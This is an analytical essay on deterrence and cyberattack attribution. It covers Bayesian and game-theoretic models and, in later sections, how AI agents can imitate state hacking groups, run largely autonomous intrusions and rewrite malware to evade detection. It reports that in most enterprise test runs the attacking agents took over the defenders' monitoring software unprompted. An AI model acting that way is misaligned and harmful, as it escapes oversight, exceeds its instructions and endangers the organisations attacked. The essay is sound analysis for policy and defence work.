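Out of 100 such attacks, A would carry out 60 and leave the fingerprint in 48. B and C would carry out the other 40 and leave it in 4. A would therefore be responsible for 48 of the 52 attacks with the fingerprint, so finding the fingerprint raises the ministry's belief that A is guilty from 0.6 to 0.92. Statisticians call this way of updating a belief Bayes' rule.

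If the ministry loses nine times as much by punishing the wrong country as it gains by punishing the right one, it should punish only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. It is just over 90 per cent sure that A is responsible, so it punishes A. In general, if the loss from a mistake is *k* times the gain from a correct punishment, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1). For an air strike, *k* might be 99, which gives a threshold of 99 per cent, while for a travel ban it might be 1, which gives 50 per cent.

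A can do a similar calculation. It gains 3 from an attack and loses 5 if it is punished. Because 80 per cent of its attacks carry the fingerprint, A expects a penalty of 4 and decides not to attack.

Now suppose B and C imitate A, so that the fingerprint appears in half of their attacks. Then suppose A also starts leaving it in only half of its own.

| | Fingerprint in A's attacks | Fingerprint in B's and C's attacks | Probability that A did it | A's expected penalty | Does A attack? |
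|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody imitates A | 80% | 10% | 0.92 | 4 | No |
| B and C imitate A | 80% | 50% | 0.71 | 0 | Yes |
| A also varies its methods | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |

When everyone leaves the fingerprint equally often, it tells the ministry nothing, and the ministry is back to the 0.6 it started with.

The threat deters neither B nor C in any of these cases. When the fingerprint is missing, the ministry never puts the probability of B's guilt above 0.56, so B can attack without fearing that the threat will be carried out.

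Deterrence may still work despite imitation if the ministry has a milder punishment. With a *k* of 2, the threshold is 67 per cent, so a probability of 0.71 is enough. But A would have to lose more than 3.75 from the milder punishment, because it expects to face it only 80 per cent of the time. The ministry therefore needs a punishment that hurts A a lot but does little damage if the attribution is wrong. Asset freezes on officers who own nothing abroad do little damage even when the attribution is right.

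### Why A does not stop altogether

The example treats the ministry's suspicions as fixed, which can't be quite right. If A stopped attacking, B and C would be responsible for every attack, and the ministry would be foolish to punish A for any of them. A would notice this and start again.

If no attacker imitates another, the two sides settle at 45 attacks by A for every 40 by B and C. A leaves the fingerprint in 36 of its attacks and the others leave it in 4 of theirs, so when the ministry finds the fingerprint, it is exactly 90 per cent sure that A is responsible and does equally well whether it punishes A or not. If it punishes A three times out of four, A's expected penalty is 3, the same as its gain. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The threat has cut A's attacks by a quarter, from 60 to 45.

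If B and C then doubled their attacks to 80, A would go back to 60, because it could now do so safely. A would be responsible for 48 of the 56 attacks with the fingerprint, so the ministry would be only 86 per cent sure that any one of them came from A.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, proved that this happens much more generally. Their model has one victim and any number of potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much the attack would be worth to it. The victim then receives a signal, which means everything it can observe, including the targets, the location of the servers and the style of the code. It can go wrong in three ways:

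- In a false alarm, the victim sees an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database, but Michigan Democrats had hired the hackers to simulate one.
- In a detection failure, the victim misses a real attack, as Iran at first missed Stuxnet.
- In a misidentification, it blames the wrong attacker, as American officials did in Solar Sunrise.

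The victim gains *y* by punishing a guilty suspect and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one, so it punishes whenever it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. The ministry's ratio of nine to one corresponds to a *y* of 0.1. Because the victim makes mistakes, a potential attacker may be punished even if it does nothing, so it attacks when its gain is greater than the extra punishment it expects from attacking.

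If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then have less reason to fear retaliation, so they attack more often. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government can't deter its enemies one at a time.

This does not lead to everyone attacking all the time, because the model has only one equilibrium. How guilty each attacker looks depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before and face at least as much punishment.

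The attackers most worth imitating are those that are already aggressive or whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. The GRU's choice to imitate North Korea in the Olympics attack fits this pattern. Baliga and colleagues also cite Turla's use of Iranian tools.

China's reputation may have had a similar effect. In the early 2000s, hackers in an operation called Titan Rain stole American data, including helicopter specifications and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says the United States did not retaliate because attribution was difficult. The trail led to Chinese internet addresses, but anyone who wanted to hide had a reason to use Chinese computers, and China could point that out. The United States may also have held back for other reasons, so the case illustrates the model but does not test it.

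In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for The National Interest, the same three scholars warn that focusing only on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to become more aggressive.

### When better detection backfires

Better attribution sometimes makes deterrence worse in Baliga and colleagues' model. In their example, either Israel or Saudi Arabia may have attacked Iran, and Iran retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure which one did.

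At first, Iran fails to detect a third of Israel's attacks and a third of Saudi Arabia's. The attacks it detects look either Israeli or Saudi. All those that look Saudi are Saudi, but so are some that look Israeli. Iran is therefore certain who attacked when an attack looks Saudi and 76 per cent sure that it was Israel when an attack looks Israeli, which is enough for it to retaliate in both cases. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent.

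Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating for attacks that look Saudi. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran loses confidence in that evidence too and stops retaliating altogether. Iran's better sensors therefore lead both Israel and Saudi Arabia to attack whenever they can.

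Better evidence can weaken deterrence even with a single suspect. Suppose the United States sometimes retaliates when it detects an apparent attack from North Korean servers, although the alarm might be false. It then discovers that a quarter of North Korea's attacks contain a snippet of code that no one else uses. When it finds the snippet, it is certain that North Korea attacked. But when the snippet is missing, it has more reason to think the alarm was false, so it retaliates less often. In this example, the probability that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

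Some improvements never weaken deterrence, such as reducing false alarms, or detecting more attacks when the victim correctly identifies who launched the additional ones. But it can be better to miss an attack than to detect it without being sure enough to punish anyone, because an unnoticed attack doesn't make the evidence about the other suspects less clear.

### Threats made in advance

A victim that can commit to a retaliation policy before an attack, for example through a military doctrine that officers have to follow, deters all the attackers at least as well as one that decides afterwards, and usually better. The best policy can mean retaliating less after weaker evidence. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a victim without a policy retaliates half the time after either moderate or strong evidence. The best policy is to retaliate three times in four after strong evidence and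 never after moderate evidence, because once the policy has deterred most attacks, a larger share of the moderate evidence comes from false alarms.

An attack's apparent origin is often weak evidence of who launched it, which counts against Finlay and Payne's proposal to allow countermeasures against whichever country an attack appears to come from.

Harsher punishments help in the model, but milder ones can do harm. Suppose the ministry can also impose a sanction, from which it gains half as much as from the original punishment but loses 1 instead of 9 if its attribution is wrong. At 92 per cent certainty, it would prefer the sanction. If A loses only 2 from the sanction, its expected penalty falls from 4 to 1.6 and it attacks. The ministry would have done better without the sanction, or with a promise not to use it.

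Prime Minister Mark Carney's remark that Canada would use its offensive capabilities "if appropriate" was a much vaguer threat. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, asked whether a government can deter attacks by claiming cyber capabilities that nobody can verify. A government can't prove how good its cyber weapons are without revealing the flaws they exploit, and a weak one has an incentive to exaggerate. Attackers therefore can't simply believe such claims, but in some equilibria partly truthful claims still deter them.

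Welburn and colleagues also derive a simple formula for how often a single attacker attacks, provided the punishment is painful enough. Under this formula, a victim can tolerate a fair amount of doubt, but more doubt leads to more attacks. Suppose the victim's alarm goes off in 80 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of quiet periods, and a mistaken punishment again does nine times as much harm to the victim as a correct one does good. The attacker then attacks 53 per cent of the time. If the victim halves its false alarms, this falls to 36 per cent.

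### When a victim should do nothing

These models assume that a victim wants to punish an attacker once it is sure enough who the attacker is. The Stimson Center (2025) sees cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve, and governments do leave known attackers unpunished.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, explain why that can be rational. Their "blame game" has one victim and one attacker, who is either vulnerable to blame or not. An attacker might be invulnerable because the victim has no suitable way to respond. After the attack on Sony, for example, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea.

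The victim gains *g* if it blames a vulnerable attacker. If it blames an invulnerable one, it loses *C*, because it looks weak or provokes another attack. It loses *n* if it stays silent, perhaps because voters are angry. A victim that doesn't know whether the attacker is vulnerable should blame it if the probability of vulnerability is greater than (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*).

With *C* = 9, *g* = 1 and *n* = 0, the threshold is 0.9, the same as the ministry's. If silence does 2 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.7. The threshold applies to the probability that blame would hurt the attacker, so a government could be certain who attacked it and still be well below the threshold.

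A victim that knows its attacker is invulnerable to blame should tolerate the attack if blaming would hurt the victim more than staying silent. Edwards and colleagues think this is why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility, and why Japan did not directly accuse China of cutting off rare earth exports to force the release of a fishing captain. The reported American decision to shelve sanctions over Salt Typhoon fits the same pattern, because punishing China could have endangered a trade truce.

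An attacker that blame can't hurt will attack however good the victim's investigators are. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, and would do better to reduce what attackers gain or find a response that hurts them. This suggests that better forensics alone would not be enough to enforce norms. But they also think conflict is less likely if both sides improve their attribution, because a state that can't tell whether blame would work may decide to attack first.

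### What the models leave out

Most of these results treat each attack separately. Edwards and colleagues count future effects only among the harms of blaming an attacker, so tolerating an attack may be a mistake if silence leads to ten more. The victim in Baliga and colleagues' model doesn't accumulate evidence across attacks either. Their North Korean example depends on this, because a snippet that appears in a quarter of attacks has a 94 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten attacks.

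Repeated attacks also change the effect of imitation. Suppose B and C still leave A's fingerprint in a random half of their attacks, and the ministry knows that one culprit carried out four attacks that all have it. The probability that A is guilty rises to 0.91, which is enough to punish. CSIS is therefore right that years of intrusions can support an accusation that one intrusion cannot. But if B and C each decide once whether to imitate A and keep to that choice, the same four fingerprints leave the probability at only 0.55. And if A leaves the fingerprint in only a random half of its own attacks, the probability stays at 0.6 however many fingerprints the ministry collects.

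The models also assume a single victim that decides alone, whereas governments often want allies to join them. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studied alliances that vote on retaliation, with jointly owned nuclear weapons in mind. In one case, each of four allies has an 85 per cent chance of voting to retaliate if the suspect attacked and a 5 per cent chance if it did not.

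| Votes needed | Chance of punishing a real attacker | Chance of punishing an innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| Three of four | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| All four | 52.2% | Less than 0.001% |

An attacker with a gain of 3 and a penalty of 5 stops only if the chance of punishment is at least 60 per cent. Requiring unanimity keeps the chance below that, even though each ally is quite reliable. These figures assume that the allies judge independently, which Aambø admits is unlikely. If all four accept the same intelligence, the chances are 85 and 5 per cent whatever the voting rule.

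Baliga and colleagues' model also leaves out retaliation by a country that is punished by mistake. In the model, a victim that becomes more willing to punish always deters attacks at least as well as before, but this might not hold if innocent countries hit back. The researchers suggest that retaliation could spread from country to country, or stop because the wronged country couldn't tell who had attacked it.

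Non-state attackers fit the models only if someone can punish them. A criminal gang may have no embassy to close and no exports to tax, so the penalty of 5 could be close to zero even if the gang's guilt is certain. The victim can instead threaten the government that shelters the gang. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Israel, which warned Hamas in 2008 that it would hold Hamas responsible for rockets fired by another group in Gaza. Such a threat can work only if the government can control the group and has something to lose.

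Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that all three teams also assume the victim has a complete list of suspects. Suppose that B and C are not imitating anyone, but the ministry in the original example allows a 10 per cent chance that the attacker is somebody it has never heard of, who leaves A's fingerprint half the time. The ministry's belief in A's guilt falls from 0.92 to 0.83, and A goes unpunished.

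## How AI can hide who is behind an attack

Models of deterrence assume that a victim can list its suspects and knows how often each leaves a given clue. AI could make both assumptions false. An attacker can tell an AI agent to behave like another country's hackers, which might lead the victim to accuse the wrong state. If many attackers use the same AI tools, their intrusions may look so alike that the victim can't accuse anyone. And if AI gives students and petty criminals the skills of an intelligence agency, victims can no longer infer from the skill of an attack that a government was behind it.

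### Five threat groups, one model

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent can pass for a known threat group. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient group, usually backed by a state. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI hacking agents and so has some interest in showing how capable they are.

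The researchers gave one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the identities of five hacking groups: APT28, Sandworm, Lazarus, APT29 and APT41. The first three are behind several well-known attacks. APT29 belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and APT41 is a Chinese group that spies for the state and steals for profit. For each identity, the researchers gave the model a long profile based on the group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups that use them. Agents on the same network otherwise received the same instructions.

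The agents attacked two simulated networks. The enterprise network had about 20 computers and imitated that of a technology company. The other had about 15 computers and imitated a hospital and a government agency, though the researchers call it military. An AI defender had half an hour to prepare before each attack, which lasted about five and a half hours. The researchers tested each combination of five identities, two networks and two defending models once, for a total of 20 runs.

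Balassone and colleagues scored all ten runs on the enterprise network as wins for the attacker, and those on the military network as nine successful defences and a draw. Their scoring was a little uneven. A win was supposed to require high-level control of the network's accounts or at least three captured computers, but one Sandworm agent received a win after capturing two enterprise computers and getting no further. Another captured two computers on the military network after the defender had stopped working, and they scored that as a successful defence. Even so, barriers between the parts of the military network generally kept the agents out, whichever group they were imitating.

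### How well the imitations matched

The researchers then listed the techniques the agents had used on the enterprise network and counted how many appeared in the assigned group's official profile.

| Group imitated | Techniques the agents used | In the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
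| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that false flags become "trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model. The paper's subtitle refers to the "collapse" of attribution by TTPs, the habits analysts use to recognise a group.

The experiment does not show this, mainly because nobody measured how well each agent matched the other four groups. The profiles overlap a great deal. According to the paper's appendix, all five share at least ten techniques that the agents used under every identity, such as running commands in PowerShell, a standard Windows tool. About three quarters of the techniques that the Lazarus agents took from Lazarus's profile are also in APT41's. An investigator with a log of the Lazarus runs might have found China almost as good a match as North Korea.

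The researchers also did not ask an analyst to name the attacker. The same model drafted the list of techniques from the logs, a person checked it, and the researchers compared it with the catalogue they had used to write the profiles. A high score therefore shows that the model can follow a description, but not that it behaves like the people described. They also never ran the agent without a profile, and an agent without one might have matched half of Lazarus's profile just by hacking in the usual way.

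The agents used only 4 to 34 per cent of these groups' documented techniques that were possible on these networks, and the researchers write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance" to the assigned profiles.

A better test would give analysts logs from several imitators, from real intrusions by the groups being imitated, and from a few runs without a profile, and ask them to name the attacker in each. This would show how often an imitation leads analysts to accuse the wrong group, which a government would need to know before deciding how much to trust this kind of evidence.

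### What the agents did not imitate

None of the agents broke in by phishing, used its own malware, encrypted its communications with the machines it had compromised or tried to remove its traces. These behaviors are among the things that distinguish the real groups. APT29 is famous for staying hidden for months or years, but in one run its imitator gave itself away by guessing passwords, which an analyst who knew APT29 would probably have found odd.

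Some of these gaps may be easy to close, and later imitators will presumably do better. The enterprise network had default passwords, which made phishing and custom malware unnecessary, and the researchers plan to try instructions that emphasize stealth more.

Evidence from outside the victim's network is harder for an agent to copy. The researchers supplied the machine that all the agents worked from, so there were no rented servers, payments or earlier victims to trace. An investigator of a real attack would look at all of these, and a government might also have an intercepted phone call. An attacker trying to pass for Turla or Sandworm would have to use servers that fit the group's history and steal the sort of files the group wants.

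An imitator that learns from a public catalogue can copy only what analysts have published. If a security company knows of a small habit that a group has and has kept it unpublished, it can check whether a suspicious intrusion shows the same habit. This gives accusers a new reason to keep evidence secret, because whatever they publish to meet Eichensehr's standard can end up in the next imitator's instructions. Her argument still holds only if accusers can publish some of what they know and withhold the rest.

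AI probably makes imitation easier. A model could shorten the months of study that the GRU needed to imitate Lazarus, and it might detect when a forged header contradicted the rest of the file. Investigators would still examine a serious attack thoroughly, using sources that no catalogue contains. The risk of misattribution is greater for routine intrusions, where a busy analyst may only compare a list of techniques with those of a few known groups.

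In the example of the ministry with three suspects, imitation by B and C cut the ministry's certainty about A from 92 to 71 per cent. AI makes a fall of that size quite plausible if the fingerprint is a list of published habits, but it makes little difference if the fingerprint is a server that only A controls.

### The same opening moves

Under every identity, the agents began by scanning the network, looking for running services and trying to guess passwords. Habits typical of particular groups appeared only later, and only on the enterprise network, where the agents got far enough to show them. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software, although none of the five profiles included instructions to do so.

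The agents therefore resembled one another at least as much as they resembled the groups they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues argue both that the imitations are good enough to frame a state and that they are too generic to tell apart. Both could be true at different stages of an attack, but traces that every agent leaves cannot frame anyone in particular, so a victim who saw only the start of the attack would not know whom to suspect.

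It is hard to say how far this would hold elsewhere, because every attacking agent in the main study used the same model, supporting software and basic instructions, including the order in which to try different kinds of attack. In a preliminary trial with another team's software, agents reproduced distinctive habits of APT28 and APT29.

Real attackers can choose among many models and tools. But in the autumn of 2026 a surprising number of them chose the same one.

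### ARTEX and its users

Hackers shared tools such as Mimikatz long before AI, but an investigator could still learn something from what the intruder did before and after running one. With an agentic offensive framework, a person sets the goal and AI agents make many of the decisions about which steps to take and which tools to use, so a pattern that looks like the intruder's habit may come from the software.

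Someone using the name "Autumn-27" published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to Faisal's *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (2026). Attackers adopted such tools quickly. In September, Google was still describing agents as something that the more advanced attackers were beginning to try, according to its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). That same month, the Chinese group Storm-0940 began a campaign with ARTEX. In October, the financially motivated group Storm-3358 started using it against financial organisations, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

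By 25 November Microsoft had seen four more groups use it: Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Microsoft considers the two Typhoons Chinese state-backed groups, and Faisal links the two Sleets to North Korea. He also counts Storm-3358 as Chinese, but attributing an attack to a gang of thieves in China is different from attributing it to the Chinese government.

A victim that found ARTEX in use on its network in late November could therefore have been dealing with Chinese or North Korean spies, thieves, or anyone else who had downloaded it. If all of these are equally likely to use ARTEX, finding it doesn't help the victim work out which of them is responsible.

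Knowing only that an attacker used some form of AI is even less helpful in identifying them. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

### How Microsoft could still name a group

Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that in October 2026 Microsoft blamed Storm-0940 for an attack on ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers. The group had also broken into organisations in government, defence, finance and energy, though most of its attempts failed.

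Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, about five years before the ARTEX framework appeared. Microsoft must therefore have recognised the group by something else, perhaps its servers, its choice of targets or what it did with stolen passwords. Shared tools are a bigger problem for attribution when the attackers are new, because investigators have no earlier activity to compare.

Microsoft's attribution stopped at a threat group aligned with the Chinese government. This is useful to a network defender and would help a diplomat make a political accusation, but it would not by itself satisfy the law of state responsibility.

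Attribution was vaguer for Cairn, a similar framework. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several universities in Asia and had allegedly found a previously unknown software flaw. "Chinese hackers" could mean an intelligence service, a contractor or students. Google also saw Cairn in intrusions at American aerospace companies.

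Some groups build their own tools instead of relying on public ones. Google also found a group linked to China building an automated attack framework, probably for spying. A private framework may leave traces that no other group leaves, which could help identify its users until somebody steals or leaks it, as happened with the NSA's DanderSpritz.

### CISA's alert

On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a short alert about agentic offensive frameworks. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Besides ARTEX and Cairn, it listed PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached, and Greig's article on the alert does not identify the attacker in any of the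 incidents.

In another article for The Record, *Microsoft* (2026), Greig writes that, according to American newspapers, attackers allegedly used ARTEX that autumn against the CIA and two other intelligence bodies. Intelligence agencies are unusually good at investigating because they can use intercepts and human sources, and they may well know more about the culprit than the public does.

CISA also said that the frameworks let hackers work faster and against more targets, but do not change their tactics. If that is right, it partly answers Balassone and colleagues, because a group that gets in with ARTEX may still use familiar tactics once inside, which analysts can recognise.

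A rise in the number of attacks can hide the attackers even when no single attack is harder to trace. Greig reports that companies that investigate breaches told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. A team with twice as many cases has half as long for each, and it will probably spend that time removing the intruder before trying to identify them.

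### Russian comments in the code

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out two weeks before CISA's alert. Its main case is a system Google calls "exploit_agent", which analyses software updates to find the flaws they fix, then attacks websites on its own. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. This goes further than the Canadian cyber agency, which wrote in a bulletin that attacks were not yet fully autonomous.

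Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers based on Russian comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. One file contained an instruction to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation" in that file, not in a chat.

Comments are easy to fake, and a model can write them in any language its user asks for. But the remark about the chat reads like something an AI assistant would write for the person it was helping. If so, the Russian probably reflects the language that person used with the assistant, which would make it a better clue than a comment written for investigators to find. Even then, Russian is the first language of many people outside Russia, and of many criminals.

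The other clues are inconclusive, so Google was right to stop where it did. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites, which might point to the GRU because it had previously attacked the French broadcaster TV5Monde. But the attackers also had a script that deleted tools left by rival hackers, which sounds more like criminals competing for the same victims.

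The system left many traces because its makers had preferred speed to stealth. The traces made it easier to see what the software had done but gave little evidence of who had started it. In an ordinary intrusion, a person types commands at certain hours, makes mistakes and takes breaks. An unattended system can work around the clock, so investigators lose the evidence of working hours.

The public attributions of that autumn varied a good deal in how specific they were:

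| Intrusions | AI tool | Most specific public attribution |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise and many other organisations | ARTEX | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government |
| Financial organisations | ARTEX | Storm-3358, a group seeking money |
| Universities in Asia | Cairn | Chinese hackers |
| French websites | exploit_agent | Russian speakers |
| Canadian government | AI-enabled tools, not specified | Nobody, as of 5 December |

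Microsoft was most successful at identifying attackers when the group already had a record. Canada's investigation was still new, so AI may have little to do with why it had not named an attacker.

### Code that a model wrote

Analysts connect one piece of malware with another using programmers' habits, such as how they name things, arrange a file or solve a familiar problem. If a model writes the code, some of those habits may disappear from it.

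Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*. They collected 1,944 malicious scripts and commands, described in plain language what each does, and used the collection to train and test small open-weight models that can run on an ordinary computer. They then compared the text of the models' malware, and its behavior in a sealed test environment, with the originals.

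The wording often differed, but the behaviour was much the same. To compare behaviour, the researchers took all the malicious events that either version caused and calculated the share that both caused. If the original causes nine events and the copy causes the same nine and one more, the overlap is 90 per cent. The median overlap was 84.5 per cent, and in 48.4 per cent of cases it was complete.

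This suggests that analysts should rely less on how code is written and more on what it does. But Pianese and colleagues did not ask anyone to identify an author, so the study doesn't measure how much harder identification becomes. The models also worked from step-by-step descriptions of the original malware, which makes similar behaviour less surprising. A real attacker might describe a plan in a distinctive way, and the program would then carry out that plan with code written in the model's style.

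An analyst might be able to tell that a model wrote a program. In May, for example, Google (2026) reported on what it judged to be the first AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. But knowing that a model wrote the code does not identify who asked for it.

Models can also rewrite malware after investigators have found it. Anthropic described a hacker whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected his malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it. Each new version has a new file fingerprint, so the indicators of compromise that one victim publishes may not help the next victim connect the two attacks.

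### Skill as a sign of a state

Investigators have often taken great skill in an attack as a sign that a government was behind it, as Rid and Buchanan did with Stuxnet. But in a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*).

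The report covers misuse of Anthropic's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most striking example is an operation by Chinese speakers that two undergraduates at a Chinese university helped run. The operators had Claude look for software flaws around the clock, with a lead agent dividing the work among other agents. One part of the operation examined the software inside network equipment and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and attackers have traditionally needed a lot of skill or money to get one.

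The people who discovered the dozen new zero-days were not an intelligence agency, though anyone who saw the zero-days in use might reasonably have suspected one.

Others in the report also did work that once took a team. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 cloud access tokens, which let software log in without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic said AI agents had done nearly all the work. A lone political activist used stolen access to AI models to target European parties.

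To take an example with invented numbers, suppose states carry out 20 of every 100 attacks on a ministry, and criminals and others carry out the other 80.

| | State attacks that look skilful | Other attacks that look skilful | Chance that a skilful attack came from a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 79% |
| With AI | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 31% |

In the second case the ministry has learned very little, because it would have put the chance at 20 per cent without looking at the attack.

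The change so far is probably smaller than these cases suggest. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. The undergraduates found only "possible" zero-days, and people who can set up a team of agents to examine network equipment are hardly novices. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, but the six groups that Microsoft has named do not appear to be beginners. A model also cannot supply the physical equipment needed to test some attacks, such as the centrifuges for another Stuxnet.

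There are signs that zero-days, at least, are becoming more common. Otto reports that Google counted 22 used by attackers in August 2026, compared with about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Skill was never a very reliable clue to who was behind an attack, as the Pentagon learned from the teenagers in Solar Sunrise.

### Telling the spy from the students

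Anthropic still told its cases apart. The longest concerns a hacker who used the name "JackPoterz" and whose behaviour matched that of Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29. Anthropic said the activity was aligned with Russian state espionage, but did not say that the Russian state had carried it out.

APT29 was also the group that the agents in *Synthetic APTs* matched best, at 80 per cent, so a match in behaviour should count for somewhat less than it used to. The choice of targets is stronger evidence. JackPoterz targeted military intelligence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, diplomats, drone manufacturers and people connected with American foreign policy. The victims included more than 20 government and defence organisations. Stealing from all of them merely to look Russian would take a lot of effort, although AI reduces that effort.

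Anthropic could also see how these people used its model, which a victim normally cannot.

If skill no longer separates states from everyone else, investigators will more often have to work out what the attacker wanted. This works well for a spy who reads generals' email, but less well for someone who finds flaws and could sell them to anybody. Suppose a ministry bought a zero-day from two undergraduates and its officers used it to attack a foreign hospital. Tracing the flaw would lead investigators to the students. The ministry would be responsible for the attack, but the victim would first have to discover that the students had sold the flaw.

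A state can also take advantage of the change by looking less capable than it is. When Salt Typhoon uses a free program from GitHub, its intrusions may look like those of a criminal or a student, and an accused government can reply that either could have done it.

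## How AI can help identify an attacker

An attacker who pays to use a company's AI model has to tell the model what to do, and the company can record those instructions. A company that rents out servers usually learns much less, because it knows that someone rented a machine but seldom knows why. Investigators can also use AI models to compare an intrusion with published analyses of earlier ones.

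### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. In November *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002.

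The hackers had built a framework that divided each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. After a person entered the target's name into the framework, Claude looked for weaknesses in the target's network, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in that its human operator took two to ten minutes to review and approve.

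Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Some of the passwords listed as obtained in Claude's output did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Some outside researchers did not believe the estimate. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to accept that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). The automated attacks of autumn 2026 have made that doubt seem outdated. The 10 to 20 per cent of the work that people did is the interesting part for attribution, because when a person approves a break-in, the AI company can read that decision and see when it was made.

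### Why Anthropic blamed China

Anthropic's report gave no evidence that China was responsible. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some to a reporter, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. His clues differ a good deal in how easily somebody else could have faked them:

| Clue | How easy it is to fake | Why |
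|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure that overlaps with that of earlier Chinese state groups | Hard | An impostor might have to take over a group's servers, as Turla did with Iranian ones |
| Behaviour like that of those groups | Fairly easy | An AI agent can copy published habits |
| Targets that suit China's Ministry of State Security | Possible, but costly | An impostor would have to attack organisations it had no use for |
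| Activity mostly from 9am to 6pm | Easy | An impostor only has to keep different hours |
| No work at weekends | Very easy | Most office workers already do this |
| No activity during a Chinese holiday | Easy | It costs the impostor a day or so |

The overlapping infrastructure could be strong evidence, but it is hard to tell from Klein's description. Two groups that use the same server are probably connected, while two that only rent from the same hosting company may be unrelated.

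The choice of targets is decent evidence of who was behind the attack, though other countries' spies also want to get into technology companies and foreign governments. An impostor who wanted the same secrets could have framed another country without changing its targets.

The last three clues in the table amount to one clue about the operators' calendar. Suppose that Chinese state hackers match each of the three 80 per cent of the time and everyone else 10 per cent of the time, and that investigators initially put the probability of Chinese responsibility at 50 per cent. One match raises it to 89 per cent, and three independent matches would raise it to 99.8 per cent. But anyone who fakes Chinese office hours will probably remember the holidays too, so if the attacker is deliberately posing as Chinese, three matches are little more informative than one. The calendar also does not distinguish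 China from all its neighbours, since the same hours would suit an office in Taipei or Singapore.

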